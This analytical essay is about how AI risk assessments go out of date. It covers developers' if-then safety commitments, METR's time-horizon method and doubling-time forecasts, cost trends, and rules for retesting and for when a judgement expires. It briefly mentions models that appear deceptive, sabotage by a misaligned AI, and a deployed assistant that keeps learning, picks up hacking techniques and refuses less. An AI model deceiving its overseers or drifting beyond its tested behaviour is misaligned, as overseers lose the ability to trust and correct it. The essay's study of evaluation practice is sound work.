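Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) applies a similar structure to promises. If a model has a specified dangerous capability, which he calls a tripwire, its developer must have specified protections in place, and must delay release or development until they are ready. His main example is a model that could give a malicious novice a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. He suggests "greater than 10 percent" as a possible meaning of "substantial". People who disagree about whether such a model is two or twenty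 years away can still agree on what should happen if it arrives.

It is hard to tell whether a model has reached the threshold. Nobody can run the ideal experiment, in which novices try to make and release a real weapon with a model's help, so testers use easier tasks. A model that fails these tasks is probably far from the threshold, but once models pass them, testers can no longer conclude much either way from the results.

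By February 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests for biological risk. When it rewrote its policy that month, Anthropic (2026) explained that it therefore couldn't argue strongly that the risk was low, but that passing the tests didn't show the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results, partly because better models were available by the time such studies finished. The company had already strengthened its safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution. In effect, it had a rule for what to do when nobody can tell whether a condition has been met, and such a rule is probably the most useful thing to add to a vague condition.

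By 2024 three leading companies had frameworks of this kind. OpenAI barred itself from releasing models above a certain risk level and from developing them further above a higher one. Google DeepMind defined dangerous capabilities but decided case by case which protections each required. Anthropic, which had published first, promised to pause if its safeguards weren't ready, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. OpenAI narrowed its conditions in 2025 when it stopped tracking persuasion. Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026:

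| | Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) | Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | A model could cause catastrophic harm | A model is highly capable, and either Anthropic clearly leads or all close competitors have strong protections |
| Promise | No training or release without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable | Delay as needed to reach a comparable standard of safety |
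| If competitors are close and careless | A footnote said Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a rival reached a danger threshold without equivalent ones | No promise to delay, though Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause |

Anthropic kept its biological safeguards and added regular public risk reports. But its promise to delay now applies only if certain facts about rivals hold, whereas the old policy treated careless rivals only as a possible exception. The company admits that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell whether those facts hold.

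Karnofsky (2026) defends the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He has worked at Anthropic since January 2025 and is married to its president, so he is not a neutral judge, but his reason applies well beyond one company. When crossing a threshold would force a company to stop for years, its staff are under pressure to conclude that the model hasn't crossed it. He also credits the old policy with getting Anthropic to build stronger defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) than it otherwise would have. This suggests that if-then commitments work best when the "then" is difficult but achievable.

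One reader replied that a company has not committed to anything if it can rewrite the condition whenever it likes. That seems right, as does the point that the company that bears the consequences of a positive finding also decides whether to make it. Giving the decision to someone else would address both problems.

### A condition with a number in it

A numerical threshold can reduce vagueness but still be hard to interpret and apply. Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is met if the company observes or expects a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities improve, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. "Double" means two years of progress in one, so if models normally improved ninefold in a year by some measure, they would have to improve 81-fold. Anthropic revised the definition in April 2026 because readers could take it to mean doubling researchers' productivity.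 It revised the definition again in July, and it acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

In November 2026 people reached several different judgements about it within nine days:

| Date | Judgement |
|---|---|
| November 2 | Anthropic may "imminently" meet the threshold |
| November 5 | METR finds it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed an early warning threshold |
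| November 9 | Anthropic does not consider that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, has met the threshold, but is uncertain |
| November 10 | Anthropic determines that it has met the threshold |

Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the last two judgements are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other rests on what the company expects from future models. The METR judgement comes from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR's estimate of a rough doubling was at the threshold, and its range extended well above and below it. A precise number does not help much when the measurement is this uncertain.

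Monitoring is hard even for the company itself. It told investors that it had noticed a previous acceleration of this kind only after it happened, according to Ghosts in the Machine's news briefing *Anthropic* (2026). Including expected progress in the condition is a sensible response because it allows a warning before the data are complete. Outside monitors can also help, but they need evidence they can publish. METR could share its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't check the reasoning.

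Meeting the threshold did not in itself oblige Anthropic to delay a model. On November 30 the company did postpone its next one by six weeks to work on safeguards, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Earlier that month, its chief executive had made a broader promise in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that he believed AI could be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". That promise depends on a belief held inside the company, which outsiders cannot observe.

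### Claims that can't be wrong, and readers who drop the "if"

A conditional claim can make it impossible to prove its author wrong. If the unlikely event happens, the author can reply that there must have been a breakthrough. In the invented example, this would be true slightly more than half the time, since 24 of the 45 percentage points come from cases with a breakthrough (24 ÷ 45 ≈ 53%). Without an agreed sign of a breakthrough, nobody could tell whether it was true.

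The author has to name in advance a sign that would show an assumption has failed, and it has to be something other than the event the judgement says won't happen. If the sign appears, the judgement lapses and counts neither for nor against the author. If the event happens and the sign hasn't appeared, the judgement counts against the author as usual. An author whose assumptions fail repeatedly has made no errors by this standard, but has given readers little to rely on.

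Choosing the conditions afterwards creates the opposite problem, because the writer can pick ones that have already come true. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on LessWrong, imagines the conditions that people might have set in 2020 for pausing AI, such as models that appear deceptive, and argues that companies should now pause because those conditions have been met or nearly met. The post is a useful reminder of how readily people get used to things that would once have alarmed them, but nobody agreed to its conditions in 2020.

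Readers can also miss the condition. In 2024 Karnofsky suggested escape clauses that would release a company from its promise if a less careful rival was close to building more capable models. When Anthropic loosened its policy, some commenters on his post accused it of breaking a promise to pause. They had reason to read the policy that way. One said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that it bound them, and the 2025 version opened by describing a "public commitment" and put the exception about less careful rivals in a footnote. Karnofsky also wished the original policy had sounded less like a unilateral commitment.

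Putting the condition in the same sentence as the judgement makes it harder to lose, but a headline writer can still cut it. It is safer to give the overall probability as well, because a reader who sees only "45%" still has a fair idea of the risk, which "unlikely" alone would not give. However, a reader who sees only the overall figure won't know to raise it to 80% if the breakthrough comes.

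## Rate estimates: reporting the speed as well as the level

Readers can learn from a conditional claim what would make a judgement fail, but usually not when to expect that. Where progress is fairly steady, they can work out a rough date from its rate. The statement "The best models can do two-hour tasks" starts going out of date from the day it appears. If the writer adds that this length has been doubling every seven months, someone reading it a year later can estimate the current figure. The best-known rates of this kind come from METR's time horizons.

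### How METR estimates a time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) first assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, and timed skilled professionals attempting them. The tasks ranged from picking out the right file in a few seconds to projects of many hours. They defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, an average that gives less weight to one very slow person. For the 21 tasks without human times, they used their own estimates.

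They then ran each AI model about eight times on every task and recorded how often it succeeded. Models generally do worse as tasks get longer, so the researchers could fit a logistic curve to each model's results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*β*(ln *h* − ln *t*)))

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero, so the chance of success is 50%.

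Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of two hours and a *β* of 0.86. The curve gives it a 77% chance of completing a half-hour task and a 23% chance of completing an eight-hour one. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is about 24 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

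The last step is to plot the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. A straight line on this scale means a constant doubling time. GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds in 2019, and o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes in 2025. The line fitted to frontier models from those years gave a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

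METR explains that a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can work unattended for two hours. Nor does it mean the model has an even chance of succeeding on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

The human times also come from people who are new to the project. Kwa and colleagues compared contractors with the people who maintained the code on some of METR's own software repairs, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. A task that takes a contractor two hours could therefore take a maintainer less than half an hour.

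### Shorter doubling times and wider margins

Later estimates have mostly been faster:

| Estimate by | Work and period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, 2025 | Software, 2019 to 2025 | 6.8 months |
| ryan_greenblatt, August 2025 | Software, 2024 only | 185 days (6.1 months) |
| ryan_greenblatt, August 2025 | Software, 2025 only | 135 days (4.4 months) |
| AISI, from METR's data | Software, 80% success, since late 2024 | 4.2 months |
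| METR, November 2026 | Software, recent models | About 3.6 months |
| AISI, November 2025 | Hacking | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | Hacking, 80% success, since late 2024 | 4.7 months |
| Lyptus Research | Hacking, since 2019 | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus Research | Hacking, since 2024 | 5.7 months |

The two single-year figures come from ryan_greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus, an AI safety research firm, applied METR's method to hacking with help from ten security professionals.

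AISI explains its revision in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Its testers timed human experts on over a third of the hacking tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. Leaving out any one model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the 4.7-month figure doesn't depend on a single release. But Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than even the faster trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a new trend.

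METR published its latest update on November 20, 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information for the 3.6-month figure and for the finding that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. Both Faisal and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describe METR's original chart as showing a doubling every four months, but the original paper gave seven months. People can evidently lose track of when a rate was estimated, as they do with test scores.

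As horizons have grown, they have become harder to measure. The top of METR's confidence interval was 4.7 times the bottom for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and about 12 times the bottom for Claude Opus 4.6 three months later. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, testers need enough tasks that it fails, and they were running out of such tasks. METR's update added much longer tasks partly for this reason.

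AISI ran into the same problem. Only six of its hacking tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task, partly because they otherwise succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. The limit keeps the results comparable over time but makes them understate what the newest models can do.

### From a rate to a date

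If the doubling time stays constant, the wait until a model reaches some threshold is

months = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ current level)

The logarithm gives the number of doublings still needed. Going from one hour to a 40-hour week takes log₂(40), or 5.3, doublings. That is about 43 months if each doubling takes eight months, and 21 months if it takes four.

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, extends METR's trend to a working day, week, month and year. From a starting point of one hour, the formula gives these waits:

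| Threshold | Doublings | At eight months each | At four months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day (8 hours) | 3.0 | 24 months | 12 months |
| Week (40 hours) | 5.3 | 43 months | 21 months |
| Month (167 hours) | 7.4 | 59 months | 30 months |
| Year (2,000 hours) | 11.0 | 88 months | 44 months |

The formula also shows that, for distant thresholds, errors in the doubling time matter more than errors in the current level. If the current level is wrong by a factor of two, every predicted date moves by one doubling time, however distant the threshold. The same error in the doubling time doubles or halves every predicted wait, which can move the date for a distant threshold by several years.

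The rate seems to be better measured than the level. An unusually easy set of tasks would raise every model's horizon on METR's measure, but if it raised them all by the same factor, the slope of the line wouldn't change. This is why Kwa and colleagues were more confident in the slope than in any single model's horizon.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested the trend by allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a four-month doubling time, a factor of 2.3 shifts the forecast dates by about five months. The analysis did not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias that could make the doubling time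 itself wrong.

### How the rates have aged

The table compares the week-long horizon reported in November 2026 with what earlier rates would have predicted. Each row starts from the best model's horizon at a given date and applies a doubling time published around then, except the last row, which gives Cotra's own median forecast. The comparison assumes the actual horizon was 40 hours at 50% success.

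| Starting point | Level at the time | Doubling time | Forecast for November 2026 | Forecast too low by a factor of | Old level too low by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 1 hour 50 minutes (o3) | 207 days | 13 hours | 3.1 | 22 |
| August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes (GPT-5) | 135 days | 26 hours | 1.6 | 18 |
| January 2026 | About 5 hours (Claude Opus 4.5) | Cotra's forecast | 24 hours (for the end of the year) | 1.7 | 8 |

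All three forecasts were too low, but each was much closer than the assumption that the old level still applied. Cotra had also given a range, with an 80% chance that the figure would be below about 40 hours. The week-long horizon is right at the edge of that range.

The comparison is rough because METR had changed its set of tasks, "about a working week" is imprecise, and the margins of error on long horizons are wide. Still, "two hours" would be a better guide than "13 hours" only if GPT-6 Astra's true horizon were below about five hours, less than half of what METR had measured for Opus 4.6 in February.

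The rate for 2025 alone worked better than the long-run rate, although it came from fewer models, but this was hard to know in advance. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 because it included only seven frontier models. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggested that the acceleration might be a one-time effect of companies quickly scaling up reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful answers. If so, the trend would have moved forward by less than a year and then returned to its old pace. The latest doubling time suggests that it hasn't returned to that pace so far.

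AISI's researchers replaced their first rate after only three months. An eight-month doubling time means 2.8-fold growth in a year, while a 4.7-month doubling time means 5.9-fold growth. Over three years, the gap widens to 23-fold versus about 200-fold. A rate estimate therefore needs a date as much as a level estimate does, and it is risky to apply one to a period much longer than the data behind it.

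AISI's statements about capability levels around then were accurate but could go out of date quickly. In April 2026 it reported that Mythos Preview had not completed Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated industrial network. A later version of the model, also called Mythos Preview, completed it in three of ten attempts.

Estimates of the rate of progress have also been badly wrong. One group of researchers measured the time horizons of models that had to answer without writing out their reasoning (their "chain of thought", or CoT). From data up to April 2026, they predicted that these horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, they put that model's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, so progress they had expected to take years took months. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all their tasks, so they couldn't give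 a precise figure, but even their lowest estimate, 8 minutes, was above the forecast for 2028.

### How long "too expensive" lasts

People often dismiss an AI capability because it costs too much to use. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $10,000 now would cost about $770 in a year and $59 in two years. The wait until it fits a budget is

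years = ln(current cost ÷ budget) ÷ ln(13)

For a budget of $100, the $10,000 task would take 1.8 years.

Estimates of this rate vary far more than estimates of the doubling time. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an analysis in which the cost of a correct answer fell 3.23-fold a year on one mathematics test and 24.5-fold on another. It also cites an Epoch AI estimate that the price per token for a given level of performance was falling 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level. At these rates, the $10,000 task could cost anywhere from $10 to about $3,100 after one year.

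Even the slowest of these rates would bring the task below $1,000 within two years. So "possible but too expensive" is usually a judgement about the next year or two, and a writer who relies on it should write "this costs $10,000 per attempt" rather than "prohibitively expensive", so that readers can redo the calculation later.

The rates cover only the cost of running the model. If a person has to spend $500 worth of time checking each result, the total cost of the $10,000 task falls from $10,500 to about $1,270 in a year, and it can't fall below $500 unless checking gets cheaper too. The rates also apply only to work that some model can already do, so they can't be used to predict when a model will manage something that none can do now at any price.

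Access can widen as quickly as prices fall. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier on several measures. A risk judgement that depends on a few companies controlling who can use a capability may therefore not hold for long after the capability first appears.

### The faster fall in pretraining loss

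The newest rate is for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text before its developer trains it to solve problems or act as an assistant. Pretraining loss measures how poorly the model predicts text it has not seen. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of the company's own code.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, so the models improved roughly seven times as fast on this measure after that date.

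The factor of seven is large partly because the earlier rate of improvement in loss was so close to zero, so it does not mean that AI capabilities are now improving seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. The models became far more capable in those years, mainly because of work done after pretraining. Someone judging progress by loss alone in late 2025 would have thought that OpenAI was making almost no progress.

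In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, published the company's loss curve. He considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but it leaves out everything the model learns from reinforcement learning.

Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR has tried to explain why the loss departs from its earlier trend while two broader capability indices do not. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. It published this as a research note, which it reviews less thoroughly than its usual reports.

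The break may also have an ordinary explanation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once. If so, the new rate reflects catching up and should fall. The measurement is also a little uncertain because OpenAI used a small sample of text. Mowshowitz doubts that the small sample produced the break but accepts that it could have.

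There is a similar dispute about Anthropic. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) took METR's estimate that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed as a sign that AI was increasingly accelerating its own development. He thought that, on a simple extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. But *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024, points out that OpenAI's models had a speed-up of about the same size in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to explain it. Anthropic may have had the same speed-up later, from training reasoning models at scale.

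The data so far fit both accounts, which lead to different forecasts. If each company speeds up once, the current rate is a reasonable guide to the next year. If AI keeps accelerating AI research, the doubling time will keep shrinking, and a forecast that assumes a constant rate will again be too low. A writer who can't tell which account is right can give a date for each, as in the table of waits for a working week or year.

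### Whether the rate holds for other work

The choice of tasks can change the measured rate of progress as well as the level. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, about half the 143 days they found on their own tasks for models from 2024. They suspected that the benchmark's time labels caused the difference, because its annotators seemed to underestimate how long a contractor would need for the easiest tasks. This would make the weaker models' horizons too short and the estimated growth too fast.

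Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress accelerated around the arrival of reasoning models on three measures, but not on a fourth, WeirdML V2. This test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such restricted conditions.

A doubling of the time horizon may not represent the same improvement at every task length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), which reanalyses METR's data, finds that the time a task takes humans is, overall, a good guide to how hard it is for AI, but that the relationship has a kink between 2 and 30 minutes. Part of the measured growth could therefore reflect where models were on the scale rather than how quickly they were improving.

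Most of METR's tasks also have answers that a computer can check, and reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. According to Newsroom America, METR's update included work that needs more judgement. METR staff did not find any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results come from a first test, so they give a level but no rate yet. Given what happened with SWE-bench, a first score of zero is weak evidence of how models will score later.

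Kwa and colleagues had some evidence that the rate would carry over to real work. They scored their longer tasks for "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the model works. Models did worse on the messier tasks, but improved at a similar pace on the messier and less messy ones. If real work is harder by a constant factor, the formula still applies with a delay. In Naam's comparison, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure, which is about five doublings, or a delay of 20 months at a four-month doubling time.

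But Naam also found that the gap was growing. Between June and October 2026, the horizon for OpenAI's internal work increased much more slowly than the extrapolation predicted. Four months is a short period, and one company's research isn't typical of most jobs. If the difference persists, though, the delay will exceed 20 months and keep growing, and nobody can calculate it from METR's doubling time. Forecasts about real work need rates measured on that work, and very few such rates exist so far.

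## Expiry dates and review triggers

Readers can use a rate of progress to update an old judgement, but only if they notice that the judgement is old and do the calculation themselves. If the writer does the calculation and states when the judgement expires, readers only have to check the date.

Assessors can limit a judgement with a calendar expiry, a review trigger or a standing duty to update it.

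| | What it means | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar expiry | The judgement lapses on a stated date unless someone renews it | METR's judgement of OpenAI's agents for "the next six months" | Progress may be faster than expected |
| Review trigger | A stated event reopens the judgement | A company releases a much more capable model | Someone has to notice the event |
| Standing duty | The assessor must update the judgement whenever it stops being accurate | The NCSC's 2024 assumption that "should be kept under review" | Outsiders can't easily tell when the assessor should have acted |

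A review date and a trigger work well together because the trigger can prompt an earlier review, and the date prompts one even if the trigger never occurs. Iacono's audit of published papers, for instance, is due for review on July 17, 2027, or earlier if the collection of papers grows or new evidence changes its proposals.

### Calculating an expiry date

The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model with its existing safeguards if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the danger thresholds. An assessor who can measure that distance can convert it into an expiry date by using cautious figures instead of central estimates in the formula for waiting times.

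Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best models have a time horizon of two hours on hacking tasks, that this horizon doubles every eight months, and that experts expect serious danger once it reaches 32 hours.

| Step | Doublings left | Months left |
|---|---|---|
| Use the central estimates | 4 | 32 |
| Allow for a true horizon of four hours | 3 | 24 |
| Allow for a doubling time of four months | 3 | 12 |
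| Subtract one month since the test | – | 11 |
| Subtract three months for retesting and improving safeguards | – | 8 |

The judgement that the best models are not yet dangerous should therefore expire after eight months, a quarter of the time the central estimates suggest.

Halving the doubling time seems a reasonable precaution, since AISI cut its own estimate for hacking from 8 months to 4.7 within three months, and two models then exceeded even the faster trend. To be cautious, METR instead used the 97.5th percentile of its projections in November 2025.

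The same numbers can be used to set a review trigger. On the cautious assumptions, the best horizon would be about 6.7 hours three months after the test. If someone measures ten hours by then, progress is faster than the assessor allowed for, and the assessor should reopen the judgement at once, even though there are still six months before it expires.

The date is only as accurate as the threshold. If the real danger begins at 16 hours, the threshold is one doubling closer and the eight months shrink to four. In fields such as persuasion and laboratory biology, nobody has a well-measured rate or an agreed threshold, so the calculation isn't possible. Assessors in those fields can only choose a fairly short period by judgement and name some review triggers, such as the results of a new trial with current models.

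### How three companies changed their retesting rules

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all began with numerical rules based on effective compute, which is the computing used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in algorithms.

| Company | First rule | Later rules |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2023: retest whenever effective compute more than doubles | 2025: test with each release that the framework covers |
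| Anthropic | 2023: retest after a fourfold increase, and every three months | 2024: after a fourfold increase or six months of improvements made after training; 2026: publish a risk report every three to six months |
| Google DeepMind | 2024: aim to retest after a sixfold increase, and after every three months of fine-tuning | 2025: test the most powerful models regularly |

If effective compute grew ninefold a year, as in an example from Anthropic, it would double in about 4 months, quadruple in 8 and grow sixfold in 10. If growth sped up to 81-fold a year, these intervals would halve without a rule change, unlike a fixed calendar interval. But effective compute misses gains from better tools and prompts, so there is good reason to set a time limit as well.

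In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between its tests from three months to six. It said the three-month interval had forced its teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing and better methods. It also disclosed that it had finished its latest tests three days late, and said the delay had led to better elicitation. This explanation is plausible, although a sceptic could object that the company doubled the interval after missing a deadline. Some of the tests from that period had lacked basic elicitation techniques, and a rushed test that misses an ability is worse than a slightly late one.

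Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publishing a Risk Report "every 3-6 months." Each report describes the company's models as of a coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. A reader could therefore be relying on seven-month-old information just before the next report appears.

Two triggers shorten that gap. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that a model used only inside the company could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds, such as sabotage by a misaligned AI. The second trigger matters because a company may use a model for months before releasing it. But Anthropic decides what counts as "significantly", and the 30 days start only when it determines that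 the model could pose those greater risks.

In its first framework, OpenAI planned to forecast risks as well as measure them, to have "lead times on safety and security measures". It now relies more on releases as triggers for review. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that the company planned to publish its findings on capabilities and safeguards with each new model.

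A model's release can be too late to trigger a review. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had run the tests over the previous few days and reached its conclusion the night before. OpenAI revisited its judgement because of a test result, and outsiders learned of it much sooner than if the company had waited to publish a report at launch.

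In *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, Rijo (2026) reports that Google's revised framework adds tracked tiers as warning levels below the red lines for some risks, including misalignment. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model against both the tracked tier and the red line for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A lower tier is a natural review trigger if models reach it well before the red line. Barnett and Thiergart doubted that anyone could currently guarantee such a gap.

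### The EU code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, uses all three devices. The version published in July 2025 requires signatories to update a model's safety report if they have reason to believe their case for accepting the risks no longer holds. Possible reasons include a serious incident, a material change in the model's abilities, and evidence that the earlier tests were misleading. For their most capable models, companies must also send the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months.

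Companies can skip the six-month update in some cases, for example if the model hasn't changed or they will release a more capable one within a month. Exempting unchanged models saves work, but people can still find better ways to use them, as the Naptime project did with GPT-4 Turbo. The company would then have to notice the new evidence and act on its general duty to update.

OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how it meets such legal requirements, and says its own Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond them. A reader who wants to know when OpenAI must reassess a model therefore has to check at least two sets of rules.

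### Matching the date to the claim

Not every claim needs the same expiry. Iacono sorts claims about AI into four types:

| Type of claim | Examples | How quickly it is likely to age |
|---|---|---|
| Current ability or ranking | Accuracy, leaderboard positions, "AI can't do this" | Fast, after a major new model or a change in the test software |
| Behaviour of a product | Refusals, speed, cost | Fast, when the company changes the product or its rules |
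| Patterns of error | Kinds of mistake, effects of prompts | Varies, since a pattern may persist when the score changes |
| Effects on people and institutions | Trust, learning, ways of working | Often more slowly, though the model still matters |

The 20% slowdown in METR's 2025 trial of programmers depended heavily on the AI tools they used. The trial also found that developers misjudge their own speed, and that finding may well last longer because it is about people.

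Iacono also proposes six practices for researchers:

1. State what type of claim the paper makes and how current it needs to be.
2. Record the exact model, the dates of the test, the settings and the tools.
3. When a journal accepts the paper, add a dated note on newer models and the conclusions they might affect.
4. For important claims that are likely to change, choose in advance a small set of cases to rerun on a newer model.
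5. Keep the original analysis intact and publish any update as a dated version, even if the conclusion stays the same.
6. Set a trigger for review, and include the model and the date when stating results.

Iacono makes clear that these proposals are untested. We don't know whether different reviewers would sort the same claims the same way, or whether a small rerun predicts the result of a full one.

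If a model scores 68% on 50 randomly chosen cases, the margin of error is about 13 points either way. A rerun of that size would easily detect a jump like the one from GPT-4o to GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified, but it could miss a change of five points. Iacono also recommends choosing difficult and safety-critical cases. Those cases are useful for checking whether a conclusion has changed, but the score on them can't be used to estimate the score on the whole test.

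### Telling readers that a judgement has lapsed

In June 2026 the heads of six cyber security agencies in Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States warned that "cyber risk assumptions can become outdated in months, not years". Their warning, which the American intelligence agency NSA published as *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), implies that any assessment in the field may need review within months.

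The notice is hard to apply because it doesn't give a cut-off date or name the assumptions at risk. A hospital with a security plan from March 2026 could not tell whether the plan had lapsed. The NCSC was more specific in December, when it said that risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was likely to be out of date.

Some advice lasts even in a fast-changing field. The practical steps in the June statement include installing security updates quickly, limiting access and replacing unsupported systems, and the agency heads wrote that "these actions are not new". A company would do better to review its security plan's assumptions about how quickly attackers find and exploit flaws than to throw out the whole plan and lose measures that still work.

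Booz Allen, the consulting firm that ranked 18 models on hacking, set a useful example of how to replace an old result. In the first edition of *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), Claude Mythos was the only model that could complete every stage of an attack. The firm soon tested newer models and issued a second edition. On the cover, Booz Allen explained that the original report was unchanged and that a new addendum "supersedes the original CWI [Cyber Weapon Index] rankings where noted."

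The rankings now have a dated web page, and Booz Allen (2026) promises to keep earlier versions available. By October 28 the index covered 30 models, Claude Opus 5 had taken first place, and four of the top ten were new. The highest score for carrying out attacks among Chinese models had risen from 47 to 70.

Because the firm kept the old text, readers can check its forecasts. In September it predicted that most models would be able to carry out a complete attack within six months. By late October, three of the 30 models had reached what it calls "autonomous frontier capability". The forecast period runs until about March 2027, although "most models" is ambiguous now that the list has grown.

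The method has weaknesses too. Both editions have the same title and document number, so a citation may not show which one the writer used. Someone reading a saved copy of the first edition won't see the notice. In the second edition, the original text still says "only 1 of the 18 models can execute the full cyber kill chain today", with no date beside "today". A short note next to each replaced finding would help readers who skip the cover.

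### Systems that keep learning

Most expiry rules are based on the assumption that a model stays the same between releases. Today's chatbots mostly do, because using them doesn't change their weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. A chatbot that remembers a user's name looks it up in stored text, without changing its weights.

A system with continual learning would update its weights while people used it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that passes its safety tests and then learns from its users for six months. It might pick up hacking techniques from security researchers and learn to refuse fewer requests, because many users who objected to a refusal had honest reasons. The test results would then no longer describe the assistant, even though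 no one had attacked it or released a new version.

A release trigger is useless for a system that keeps learning after release, because there may be no further release. A calendar date is not much better, since an assistant with a million users may change more in a week than one with a thousand users changes in a year. The trigger therefore has to depend on how much the system has changed. For example, the developer could retest after a set number of learning updates, or when the system's answers to a fixed set of questions differ too much from the tested version's.

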